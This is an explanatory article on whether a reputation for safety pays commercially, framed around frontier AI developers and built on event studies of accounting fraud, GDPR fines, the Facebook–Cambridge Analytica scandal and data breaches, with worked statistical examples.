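# Does a reputation for safety pay? Evidence from technology firms and its bearing on frontier AI

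## The claim, and how share prices are used to test it

A company's safety reputation is what customers, investors, staff and officials believe about how well it prevents harm, which can differ a good deal from how well it actually does. Economists have tried since the early 1980s to put a money value on such reputations, mostly by measuring how a firm's market value changes after a product recall, an air crash or an accounting fraud. Some frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far) and some of their supporters believe that responsible companies do better commercially. If they are right, competition will push the industry towards caution without much help from the law, but if they are wrong, a developer that spends heavily on safety carries a cost that its rivals can avoid.

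Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the claim in public. He told Fortune in December 2025 that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what corporate buyers want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025). Kahn also attributes the sales to Claude's better performance than its rivals at tasks companies pay for, above all writing code. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic faced "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that "all this safety stuff" made it harder. The two remarks are compatible, since safety work can bring in customers and still cost more than those customers are worth.

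### Four claims in one

The claim that responsibility pays can mean four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that markets punish carelessness, that markets reward care, that careful firms do better than their rivals, or that the reward for care exceeds its cost.

Punishment is the easiest to study because failures have known dates. A researcher collects cases of recalls or data leaks and measures how much value or business each company lost beyond what it would have lost anyway.

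Customers and lenders may penalize a company for a safety failure but not reward it for preventing one. Buyers who think about safety only after something goes wrong will treat a careful company the same as a careless one that has been lucky. To show a reward, a study has to find that customers pay more or choose a company more often, or that lenders charge it less, when it has visibly taken a precaution that an otherwise similar company has not.

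Showing that careful firms outperform their rivals requires comparing whole companies over years, which is difficult because the companies differ in many ways besides safety. Profitable companies can afford large safety teams, so profit and safety may go together even if the safety teams add nothing to profit. Claude's skill at coding creates the same problem, because sales figures don't distinguish buyers who chose it for its coding from buyers who chose it for its caution.

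A board of directors would most like to know whether the reward for safety exceeds its cost, but outsiders rarely have the figures to work this out. They would need to know what the company spent on safety staff and testing, and what it lost by launching late and refusing contracts. A careful firm could outperform every rival and still lose money on safety, if it would have done even better without these costs.

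Studies of scandals can show only whether markets punish carelessness. Their samples leave out firms that took care, and they do not measure what taking care costs. Suppose a scandal would cost a company $1 billion and the chance of one in a given year is 5%. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the precautions that would remove the risk cost $80 million a year, a company that looks only at profit will skip them, however large a penalty a study finds. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the penalty, and researchers seldom know it. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined American firms that regulators had caught falsifying their accounts, but had no count of the firms that escaped. They compared the number caught with the number of companies that restated their accounts, which gave a very rough detection rate of 40%, or 80% if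 half of the restatements were innocent.

### From a price fall to an abnormal return

An event study estimates the effect of a piece of news by comparing a share's return around the news with the return expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method back to 1933, when James Dolley studied 95 stock splits, and dates its modern form to the late 1960s. If investors are rational, the share price immediately reflects everything they expect the news to cost the company, including the loss of customers over the next five years, so researchers can estimate that cost from a few days of prices instead of waiting for years of accounts.

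The researcher first identifies the event date, which *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines as the day the market first learns the news. If newspapers report a leak in January and the company pays a fine over it in June, the event date is in January. The researcher then chooses the event window, the days on and around that date in which to look for a reaction. Many studies include a day on either side, because a company may publish after the exchange has closed and rumours may circulate the day before. Ekkayokkaya et al. advise keeping the window as short as possible.

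Next comes a record of how the share normally behaves. The researcher takes an estimation window, often the 120 or 250 trading days before the event window, and fits a straight line that relates the share's daily returns to the market's:

expected return = a + b × market return

This line is the market model. The number a is the share's average return on a day when the market stands still, and b is its sensitivity, so that a share with b = 1.3 tends to lose an extra 1.3% for every 1% the market falls. The event days stay out of the estimation, because otherwise the scandal would help to define what counts as normal. Then

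abnormal return = actual return − expected return

and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days of the event window.

The last step is to test whether chance alone could produce a CAR of that size. The standard deviation of past returns around the fitted line measures how much the share's daily return usually differs from the line's prediction. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of days in the window gives the standard deviation of the CAR. Dividing the CAR by this figure gives a test statistic. Without any news, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 one time in twenty, and economists by convention call a result outside that range statistically significant.

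For example, an invented company is worth $100 billion, and its shares fall 2% on the day a newspaper reports that it exposed customers' private conversations. The market falls 0.5% the same day. Over the previous 250 days, a was 0.05% and b was 1.3. The expected return is therefore 0.05% + 1.3 × (−0.5%) = −0.6%, and the abnormal return is −2.0% − (−0.6%) = −1.4%. On this estimate, the news cost shareholders $1.4 billion, and they would have lost the other $600 million without it. Whether the $1.4 billion loss is distinguishable from chance depends on how much the share price usually moves from day to day.

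| | Steady share | Volatile share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily abnormal returns | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Abnormal return on the day | −1.4% | −1.4% |
| Test statistic | −2.33 | −0.70 |
| Chance of a move this large, up or down, without news | about 2% | about 48% |
| Abnormal fall needed for significance | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The volatile share moves this much about every other day. A scandal could reduce the company's value by 3%, $3 billion in this case, without the test detecting it. Widening the window to three days does not help. If the abnormal returns on the neighbouring days are −0.3% and −0.4%, the CAR is −2.1%. The steady share's score is then −2.02, only just significant, and the volatile share's is −0.61.

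For this reason, MacKinlay considers tests on a single event unlikely to be useful, and researchers average over many events. If 20 companies as volatile as the one in the right-hand column lose 1.4% on average, the statistic reaches −3.1, provided the 20 events are independent. In MacKinlay's tables, with a standard deviation of 2%, a true effect of 2% is statistically significant 17% of the time with one company and 99% of the time with 20. A true effect of 0.5% is detected only 20% of the time with 20 companies, and detecting it half the time takes more than 60. With 50 companies and a true effect of 1%, the chance of detection drops from 94% with daily returns to 12% with monthly ones. Event studies are therefore informative about the days around a scandal but much less so about the year after it.

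### Reputational loss as a remainder

Part of any fall in value comes from fines, compensation and the cost of putting things right. Researchers subtract these costs from the fall and call what remains the reputational loss.

reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − compensation − repair costs

Karpoff and colleagues applied a version of this to 384 firms that American authorities had pursued for false accounts. The firms lost $152.5 billion of market value in all on the days when news of the cases came out. Fines took $5.0 billion and settlements with shareholders $8.6 billion. Accounting fraud needs one further subtraction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price in the first place and some of the fall only brought it back to where honest accounts would have put it. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that correction at $37.4 billion. In billions of dollars, then:

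152.5 − 5.0 − 8.6 − 37.4 = 101.5

The remaining two thirds of the loss was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. Not all of it is strictly reputational. It includes sales lost when customers went elsewhere and the higher interest that lenders charged, but also the time managers spent on the investigation and the cost of new internal controls.

Timing causes a deeper difficulty. Investors react on the day the news breaks, when they can only guess at the fines, but the researcher subtracts the fines that courts and regulators imposed, often years later. Karpoff and colleagues assume that the guesses are right on average. The invented company that lost $1.4 billion eventually pays $400 million in fines and compensation and $200 million for repairs, so the calculation gives a reputational loss of $800 million. If investors feared $1 billion in fines and compensation on the day, however,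 only $200 million of the fall reflected lost trust. The other $600 million reflected penalties that the company never had to pay, but the calculation counts it as reputational loss. If investors had expected only $100 million in fines and compensation, the true reputational loss would be $1.1 billion, and the calculation would understate it.

Such errors may cancel out over hundreds of cases, but there is no reason to expect that in a single famous case. When a harm is new and no court has ruled on it, investors may all be wrong in the same direction. The remainder also includes costs that companies never disclose, such as lawyers' fees. Karpoff and colleagues calculated that even if these undisclosed costs had equalled all the fines and settlements together, the remainder would still have been more than half of the total loss.

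British enforcement in the 2000s allowed a cleaner test. The Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept their investigations secret until they had finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits hardly ever followed, so investors did not have to guess the legal costs. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied 40 such cases and found an average CAR of −1.68% over three days, with reputational losses nearly nine times the fines. This is good evidence that the large remainders in American studies are not only the result of misjudged legal costs.

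In the British cases, the share-price reaction also depended on who was harmed. In the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, the average CAR was −2.62%. The other 14 involved third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither customers of the company nor investors in it, such as harm from lax checks against money laundering. The average CAR in those cases was +0.24%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With only 14 cases, the figures would also fit a true average loss of about 1%, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Investors may penalize carelessness only when it hurts the people a company trades with.

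### What can go wrong

An abnormal return measures how a share price moved against a benchmark, and the online textbook chapter *Event Studies* calls it "a descriptive object". Treating the movement as the effect of the news requires further assumptions, which can fail in several familiar ways.

Investors may expect news before it is announced. If they already put the chance of a scandal at 60%, and the scandal would cost the company 5% of its value, the price will have dropped 3% beforehand and the announcement will remove only another 2%. In MacKinlay's example of 600 earnings announcements by large American companies, firms with good news had an abnormal gain of 1.0% in the 20 trading days before the announcement, about as much as they gained on the day itself. A company that everyone thinks careless may therefore lose little when it fails again, while a trusted one loses a lot, and an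 event study would then make the careless company look like the safer investment. An event study would also miss a steady reward for care, because that reward would be in the share price every day.

Other news can also move the price on the same days, and such confounding events are common enough that excluding them can shrink a sample badly. Armour and colleagues began with 83 sanctions against listed companies or their subsidiaries and kept 40. They dropped 28 because word had leaked, seven because the regulator had not said how much compensation the firm would pay, three because the company had changed hands, and five because newspapers carried other news about the firm within a day of the announcement.

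The benchmark can also be distorted, particularly when a study uses an index of the company's own industry. One company's failure often raises or lowers the value or sales of its rivals, an effect called a spillover. When Intel disclosed delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its competitor AMD rose. An index containing AMD therefore made Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal loss too large, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen explain in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026). They expect the problem to be worse in AI, where one announcement can move share prices in several industries. Shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026 after Anthropic released a tool for legal work.

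Averaging over many companies helps only if each adds new information, but scandals tend to strike similar companies, sometimes in the same week, so their abnormal returns can be correlated. In the earlier example of 20 volatile shares, the statistic was −3.1. If the abnormal returns of any two have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.45% to 1.16% and the statistic shrinks to −1.2, which is not statistically significant. When Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, corrected for this correlation and for the extra volatility that news brings, the average effect of cyber incidents on share prices was no longer significant.

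Published results also tend to overstate effects, because journals prefer significant results to null ones and a researcher can try several windows and benchmarks and report the most striking result. Small samples make this bias worse. The volatile share in the table needs an abnormal fall of 3.9% to reach statistical significance, so if a scandal's true effect is a 2% fall, any single-event study that finds a significant loss will report about twice the true effect or more. Someone who read only the significant studies would badly overestimate what scandals cost. Reporting every window partly guards against this. Armour and colleagues give −1.26% for the day of the announcement alone and −1.16% for that day and the next, alongside their three-day figure.

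### Companies without a share price

These tests require publicly traded shares, and in early 2026 neither OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nor Anthropic had any. The share prices of their backers are a poor substitute. Amazon has committed $8 billion to Anthropic, according to Kahn, but Amazon is worth trillions of dollars, so even a large change in Anthropic's fortunes would be lost in the ordinary daily movements of Amazon's share price.

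App downloads are the closest substitute for a daily share price. Analytics firms estimate them each day, so a researcher can compare downloads after a scandal with the earlier trend and with rival apps over the same days, much as an event study compares returns. But downloads are free, and they are weak evidence of how many users will still be paying in six months. Sales figures are better evidence of that, but they arrive late and companies choose whether to release them. Companies often report a "run rate", which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Surveys of corporate buyers provide some of the missing information, though their sponsors may have a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published one that put Anthropic's share of the corporate market in 2025 at about a third and OpenAI's at 25%. OpenAI disputed the numbers.

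Funding rounds put a value on the whole company, $183 billion in Anthropic's case at the time of Kahn's article. But rounds are months apart, and in between a developer may release two models and sign a dozen large customers, so the effect of a scandal or a safety measure cannot be separated from the rest. Developers also negotiate the price with a small group of investors, who often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, so the headline valuation can hold steady while these investors' confidence falls.

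## Fines for misusing personal data

Since May 2018, regulators in the European Union have been able to fine companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with information about people in the EU. Each fine has a date, an amount and a named company, so the fines suit an event study. Privacy violations also tend to harm a company's own users, and Armour and colleagues found that investors in Britain reacted to misconduct when it harmed a firm's own customers or investors.

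*The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 announcements of GDPR fines, mostly against European listed companies. The average cumulative abnormal return up to three days after the announcement was about −1%, and the lost market value was usually far larger than the fine.

The ratio of the loss in market value to the fine depends mostly on the size of the company. For a company worth €50 billion, a €10 million fine is 0.02% of its value. A 1% fall in its shares costs the owners €500 million, fifty times the fine, and a 1% rise would gain them as much. The ratio doesn't show whether the fine caused the fall, which usually can't be determined for a single company.

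Facebook's shares illustrate how hard it is to detect a fine's effect on a company's share price. Figures in *The impact of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data scandal* (Jeleskovic and Wan, 2024) imply that Facebook's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 1.5% in early 2018, or 3% over four days. The company was worth $439 billion in late March of that year, according to *Facebook Stock Is in the Red for the Year* (Shen, 2018). A 1% loss would have been $4.4 billion, but a company this volatile loses 1% or more over four days about 37% of the time without any news. For a standard test to detect its effect, a fine would have had to take nearly 6%, or $26 billion, off Facebook's value.

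Averaging over 25 companies reduces the noise. If all of them were as volatile as Facebook and their returns were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.6%, and an average of −1% would give a test statistic of −1.7, just short of significance. The same average would be significant if the companies were steadier, with daily standard deviations below about 1.3%. An average loss of 1% is therefore believable but fragile, since four companies that each fell 6% for unrelated reasons would produce it even if the other 21 did not move.

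Not all of the 1% reflects lost trust, either. Regulators often order a company to change the practice as well as pay a fine. If the practice was profitable, investors will lower their valuation of the company to account for the lost profits, and researchers count that drop as reputational loss.

Orlando and Pulcini (2025), in *High-Profile GDPR Fines and Their Financial Impact on Listed Firms*, looked only at fines above €1 million and found that companies' reactions differed widely. They used a cluster analysis, which groups cases with similar patterns, to separate firms that were more exposed to reputational and regulatory risk from firms whose shares held up better. Ordinary volatility would produce some of this variation. If every fine cost its company exactly 1%, and the companies were as volatile as Facebook, most of their four-day returns would still fall between −7% and +5%. Orlando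 and Pulcini also searched for the time windows in which share prices were most sensitive, which picks up chance movements along with real ones. A company can't learn much from the average about what its own fine would cost.

### Whether investors reward attention to privacy

Fines concern companies that regulators have caught. *Does the Market Value Attention to Data Privacy?*, by Boroomand, Leiponen and Vasudeva, instead examines whether ordinary companies that gave more attention to privacy were worth more.

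They started with 1,259 American listed companies in information, finance, retail and health care. From 8,707 of the companies' annual reports, filed between 2010 and 2019, they extracted every sentence containing the word "data", about 129,000 sentences. A topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together, sorted the language into seven topics, including privacy. The model estimated how much of each sentence belonged to each topic. They then added up the privacy portions of all the sentences in a report to measure the company's attention to privacy that year.

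Companies that did business in the EU paid more attention to privacy after the EU adopted GDPR. So did companies whose competitors did business there or had suffered a data breach. Boroomand and colleagues found that this extra attention lowered companies' Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. They conclude that attention to privacy cost companies more than it brought in through higher prices or a larger market share. The loss was smaller for companies that had machine learning patents or also sold in countries with weak privacy laws, possibly because they found it easier to go on profiting from data.

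Writing about privacy is an imperfect sign of protecting it. Nearly half of the sentences come from the part of the report where companies must list their risks, and a company may write more about privacy there because it faces greater privacy risks. The measure also rises with the number of sentences, so a company will score higher simply by writing more about data.

Establishing cause and effect is even harder. Boroomand and colleagues used GDPR and breaches at other companies as instruments, meaning outside events that change how much attention a company gives to privacy. The method gives the right answer only if these events affect market value through attention alone. But GDPR also restricts profitable uses of data, whether or not a company writes about them in its annual report, so the law itself may explain some of the loss in market value attributed to attention.

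Fabio Motoki, a lecturer in accounting, and colleagues estimated that cost more directly. The University of East Anglia reported their finding that companies that had to comply with GDPR lost between 0.6% and 1.1% of their market value in the week it became enforceable, or $42 billion to $76 billion in total. These companies also invested more in data protection than others and had fewer breaches, which saved them between $205 million and $561 million a year. If those savings continued forever and investors discounted them at 5% a year, they would be worth $4 billion to $11 billion today, well below the loss.

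The timing makes the estimate of the loss uncertain. The EU adopted the law in 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare, so investors should have allowed for most of the cost long before that week. Other news that week could also have moved all these companies' shares at once. The evidence for a cost is therefore weaker than the dollar figures suggest, but neither study shows investors paying extra for privacy.

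### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The case of Facebook, now called Meta, can be followed over a longer period because the scandal, the investigation and the fine came months apart. Aleksandr Kogan, an app developer, had used a personality test on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which used it to target advertising. The New York Times reported on Saturday 17 March 2018 that the firm had the profiles of 50 million people, a figure that later rose to as many as 87 million. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, soon confirmed that it was investigating, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to testify before Congress.

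| Date in 2018 | News | Facebook's shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | First trading day after the story | −6.8% | Jeleskovic and Wan |
| 26 March | FTC confirms its investigation | −5% by mid-morning | Shen |
| 10 April | Zuckerberg testifies before Congress | +4.5% | Jeleskovic and Wan |
| 26 April | First-quarter results beat forecasts | more than +8% at the opening | Jeleskovic and Wan |
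| 26 July | Facebook has warned of slower growth and higher costs | −19.2% (abnormal return) | Jeleskovic and Wan |

The first fall is too large to put down to chance. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2% that day (Fortune, 2018), so if Facebook's shares usually moved one for one with the index, the abnormal return was about −4.8%, or three times the daily standard deviation. But lost trust can't explain all of it. The EU was planning to tax technology companies on their revenue, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 4% although it had no part in the scandal. Investors seem to have expected tighter rules for the whole industry. Facebook lost only about three percentage points more than Alphabet, and part of that difference reflects the prospect of penalties aimed at Facebook alone.

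The effect on other technology companies depends on the benchmark. Bloomberg's *Facebook Controversy Drives Down Shares of ‘FANG’ Companies* (2018) described Facebook as dragging down Amazon, Netflix and Alphabet. Jeleskovic and Wan, by contrast, found that 37 American technology companies, including Facebook, had an average CAR of +0.9% by the third day after the story broke. They measured returns against the Nasdaq 100, which gives the largest companies the most weight, but weighted all 37 companies equally in their average. When the largest companies fall, they pull the index down, so a small software company whose share price has not moved appears to have gained. The positive average had also disappeared by the fifth day, so it is poor evidence that Facebook's rivals profited from the scandal.

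Regulation also seems to explain the rebound in April. Investors learned little from Zuckerberg's testimony about whether users still trusted Facebook, but they could see how Congress treated him, and the rise in the shares suggests they had feared worse. The price rose from a low of $152.22 on 27 March to $166.32 on 11 April, according to DiCesare, who counted 40 analysts recommending the shares and only two advising clients to sell. Axios' *Facebook stock plummets after warning of slower revenue growth* (2018) reports that the shares stood at a record high on 25 July, minutes before Facebook published its second-quarter results. The price had recovered in four months, although it might have been higher without the scandal.

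Facebook's users and advertisers hardly reacted. In its *Second Quarter 2018 Results Conference Call* (2018), Facebook reported 2.23 billion monthly users and 1.47 billion daily users, both up 11% from a year earlier. It had lost about a million monthly users in Europe, which it attributed to GDPR. Advertising revenue rose 42% to $13.0 billion, because Facebook showed 21% more ads and charged 17% more for each. Advertisers provided almost all of its revenue, and the leak had not harmed them. The users were in a sense third parties, because they supplied the data but did not pay. They could punish Facebook only by leaving or spending less time there, and most stayed.

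Facebook kept growing, but more slowly. In the first quarter of 2019, monthly users rose 8% from a year earlier, to 2.38 billion, and revenue rose 26%, according to Inquirer's *Privacy fine set-aside dents Facebook's profit* (2019). Without a comparable company that had no scandal, nobody can say how much faster Facebook would otherwise have grown. The figures rule out a mass departure of users, but they would not reveal a small, lasting loss of users or of the time they spend on Facebook.

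### The fall of July 2018

Facebook's worst day came four months after the Cambridge Analytica disclosures. Its shares fell by as much as 23% in after-hours trading on 25 July, and over the next day it lost roughly $120 billion in market value. Jeleskovic and Wan connect this fall with the scandal. The abnormal return was nearly 13 times the usual daily standard deviation, so the fall was certainly not chance, but its connection with the scandal is much less certain.

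The results were mixed. Profit per share was slightly above forecasts, but Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users instead of the 1.49 billion analysts expected. The outlook it gave investors was much worse. David Wehner, the finance chief, expected the rate of revenue growth to drop by a high single-digit percentage in each of the next two quarters. He said exchange rates would stop helping, Facebook was promoting its Stories feature, which earned less from advertising, and users were getting more choices about privacy.

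Wehner also expected the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, to shrink from 44% to the mid-30s over several years. On the same revenue, a drop to 35% would cut operating profit by a fifth. If investors had assumed that the margin would hold, that would be enough to explain the 19% fall, even without any loss of trust. But Zuckerberg had warned investors on earlier calls that spending on security would hurt profits, so slower growth probably accounts for part of the fall as well.

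Only some of the new spending was for safety and security. Facebook planned to spend the rest on virtual reality, marketing, video and other content, and on data centres and staff to support its growth. The privacy choices were partly a response to GDPR, which the EU had adopted two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal became widely known. The scandal very likely made Facebook spend more on security than it had planned, but Facebook did not give figures separating this from the other causes.

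The $120 billion that shareholders lost overstates the penalty for Facebook's carelessness, because part of the loss was the cost of precautions. Facebook would have had to pay for many of those precautions earlier if it had been careful from the start.

### Why the shares rose on a $5 billion fine

In April 2019 Facebook set aside $3 billion for a settlement with the FTC and warned that the cost could reach $5 billion. Its shares rose more than 10% in after-hours trading. Paul and Rana (2019), in *Facebook beats profit estimates, sets aside $3 billion for privacy penalty*, wrote that the announcement had calmed investors, but Facebook reported profits far above forecasts at the same time, and those alone could have caused the rise.

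Facebook's shares closed up 1.8% on Friday 12 July, when news came out that the FTC's commissioners had voted three to two for a fine of about $5 billion, according to Reuters' *U.S. regulators approve $5 billion Facebook settlement over privacy issues* (2019). The shares rose another 1.1% when the FTC published the terms on 24 July, leaving the company worth more than $584 billion, according to Banglanews24's *Facebook to pay record 5 billion for privacy lapses*.

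A rise of 1.8% in a company of that size is worth about $10 billion, twice the fine. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the settlement was too lenient, though critics could reasonably read it that way. If Facebook's shares were still as volatile as in early 2018, they would move at least that far, up or down, on almost one ordinary day in four. Leaving aside the market's own movement that Friday, the true effect of the news could have been anything from a loss of about $7 billion to a gain of nearly $30 billion. The price is fairly good evidence that the settlement was not a disaster for shareholders, but it can't establish that they were pleased.

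There is still a good reason to expect relief. Suppose that before the settlement investors see an 80% chance that the company will pay $5 billion and nothing more. They give the other 20% to a settlement that also restricts its advertising, which would cost it a further $60 billion. The expected cost is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 65 = 17

or $17 billion, and the shares are already lower by that amount. When the company agrees to pay $5 billion with no such restriction, it regains $12 billion. Shareholders are still $5 billion worse off than if the company had never broken the rules, but an event study of the settlement date alone would report that a fine had made them richer.

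Facebook's case fits this description quite closely. Investors had known since April that the fine might reach $5 billion, so the amount was little surprise by July. They did not know what else the FTC would demand. Axios' *Facebook shareholders breathe sigh of relief on $5 billion FTC fine* (2019) reported that the Democratic commissioners had been holding out for tougher conditions.

The $5 billion penalty that the FTC (2019) announced against Facebook was almost 20 times the largest that any authority had previously imposed for a privacy or data security violation. For the next 20 years, Facebook also had to review the privacy of every new product before release and answer to an independent privacy committee on its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. But the penalty was only about a month's revenue, and Facebook could go on selling advertising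 targeted by people's behaviour. Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected to this. Chopra (2019) wrote that the violations were "a direct result of the company's behavioral advertising business model". If Chopra was right, the settlement left the cause of the violations in place, and investors had reason to be relieved that Facebook could keep its business model.

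A share price may also rise because uncertainty has ended, even if the outcome is no better than expected. Some investors will pay more for a company with a known bill of $17 billion than for one that may owe $5 billion or $65 billion. This effect is probably small, because large investors own shares in hundreds of companies and a legal risk to one of them has little effect on their total holdings. Most of the rise should come from the company escaping the worst outcome.

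To find the full cost of an offence, a researcher therefore has to add up the share-price reactions to the first report, to the investigation and to the penalty, as Karpoff and colleagues did for accounting fraud. Many studies of privacy fines measure only the reaction to the penalty, so they can understate the cost or even show a gain where there was a loss.

### Privacy fines in 2025 and 2026

Investors have plenty of time to prepare for European fines. On 21 September 2026 Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises Google for the whole EU, fined the company €403 million for how it had handled location data. The Data Protection Commission (2026) had opened the inquiry in February 2020, more than six and a half years earlier, after complaints from consumer organisations, and the decision covered conduct that ended that month. The regulator found that Google had processed some of the data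 unlawfully, kept it for too long and told users too little, and gave the company six months to comply.

A study of Google's share price around that date would have almost no chance of finding an effect. The fine is roughly 0.06% of Alphabet's March 2018 value of about $761 billion. If Alphabet's daily abnormal returns varied as much as Facebook's did that year, a one-day fall would need to reach about 3%, or $23 billion, to be statistically significant. The order to change Google's practices could matter more to investors than the money, but its effect would have to be about fifty times the fine to be detectable.

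Companies can also put off paying for years. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that an Irish court must confirm each fine before it is due, and that the regulator has collected barely €20 million of the about €4.5 billion it has imposed. The €4.5 billion includes more than €530 million from four large inquiries that the regulator finished in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. The Irish fines total roughly what Facebook agreed to pay the FTC in 2019. An investor who expects a company to appeal, pay late and perhaps pay less has little reason to sell its shares on the day a fine is announced, whatever users think of the offence.

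## Data breaches

A data breach exposes information that a company was supposed to keep private, usually because hackers broke in or an employee made a mistake. Many laws require companies to disclose breaches, so researchers can study far more breaches than privacy fines. Some researchers also include other cyber incidents, such as attacks that shut down a company's systems without exposing any data.

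Researchers who pooled 63 studies, covering 20,936 announcements of security breaches, found a significant drop in share prices. This method, called meta-analysis, reduces chance errors, but it can't remove an error that most of the studies share, such as a significance test that is too lenient. Many of the 63 samples probably also include the same famous breaches, so there is less independent evidence than the total suggests.

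### What makes the fall larger or smaller

In the pooled results, the drop varied with the type of breach, the date, the country and the size of the company. For example, an early study by Campbell and colleagues (2003) found significant losses when outsiders had obtained confidential data and no significant losses when they had not, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues.

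The evidence on size is harder to interpret. Since 2023, American listed companies have had to report any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) tracked share prices around 54 of these reports, from the day before each was filed to five trading days after. Prices fell by an average of 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%.

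Block did not subtract overall market movements, although these are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly eight percentage points. A bigger problem is that Block sorted companies by their current market value instead of their value before the filing. A company whose shares collapsed after a breach was therefore more likely to count as small, which exaggerates the gap. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, and Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *HACKED*, found the opposite pattern, with larger falls at larger companies. However, Tosun's companies were mostly very large, so that comparison provides little evidence about small ones.

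Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Breach Announcements on Company Value in European Markets*, collected 45 breaches from 2017 to 2019. After leaving out one extreme case, they found no significant loss in share value overall, although Spanish companies did lose value. The excluded company, the currency exchange Travelex, had an abnormal return of −75% over three days and later went into administration, which was blamed partly on the attack and partly on the pandemic. The other 44 companies gained about 0.1% on average, but including Travelex would have turned this into a loss of about 1.6%. A board may reasonably worry more about a small chance of ruin than about the average breach.

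Studies also disagree about whether investors' sensitivity to breaches has changed. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found smaller losses after the attacks of September 2001 than before, but Maréchal and colleagues found no trend between 2012 and 2022.

### Two corrections to the significance test

This last study, a later version of the work by Celeny and colleagues, is the most serious challenge to the pooled result. Maréchal and colleagues filtered 106,248 news headlines down to 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American companies. Their main benchmark extends the market model to allow for the usual differences in return between small and large companies, and between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to book value. The average three-day CAR was −0.74%, close to the −0.77% that Kamiya and colleagues reported in 2021.

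The dispute is about whether chance could produce an average fall of this size. Suppose 100 companies suffer breaches and lose 0.8% on average over three days. In calm times, each company's three-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 4%. If the companies' returns are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 4% ÷ √100 = 0.4%, and the test statistic is −0.8 ÷ 0.4 = −2.0, which is barely significant.

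But returns vary more than usual when a breach becomes public. Some companies' shares fall by 10%, while others rise because investors had feared worse. If the standard deviation around the news is 6% instead of 4%, the standard deviation of the average is 0.6% and the statistic shrinks to −1.33. Statisticians call this extra volatility event-induced variance. They correct for it by estimating the standard deviation from returns around the events themselves instead of from earlier returns.

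The other correction is for returns that move together. If the average correlation between companies is r, the standard deviation of an average over n companies is larger by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Maréchal and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012. But 100 companies form 4,950 pairs, so even this small correlation multiplies the standard deviation of the average by √(1 + 99 × 0.012) = 1.48. Applying this factor after the first correction raises the standard deviation from 0.6% to 0.89% and changes the statistic to −0.90.

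Maréchal and colleagues applied both corrections to 126 incidents at 48 companies with complete price records, where the average fall was 0.84%. They also scaled each return by the share's usual volatility, so that a few erratic shares would not dominate the result.

| Test statistic | Invented example | Maréchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | −2.00 | −2.58 |
| Corrected for correlation only | −1.35 | −2.10 |
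| Corrected for both | −0.90 | −1.23 |

Extra volatility matters more than correlation here. The ratio of the last two figures implies that returns around the incidents varied about 1.7 times as much as usual. The correction for correlation may be too strict, since companies' returns are correlated mainly on the same days and these incidents were spread over almost nine years. But even without that correction, the statistic would fall short of 1.96.

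The corrected average of −0.84%, with a test statistic of −1.23, is consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 2.2% to a gain of about 0.5%, so it doesn't show that cyber incidents cost shareholders nothing. Some of the extra volatility may also reflect real differences between incidents, with a few ruinous and most trivial. If so, even an exactly measured average would be a poor guide to what any one company stands to lose.

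Maréchal and colleagues did find larger effects in parts of the sample. Incidents in which data leaked cost companies about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion on average. The median was only $105 million, so a few giant companies account for most of the total loss. The effect is significant at the 5% level or only at the more lenient 10% level, depending on the estimation method. The researchers tested ten types of incident, and even if none had an effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test. But earlier research had already singled out data leaks, which makes a fluke less likely.

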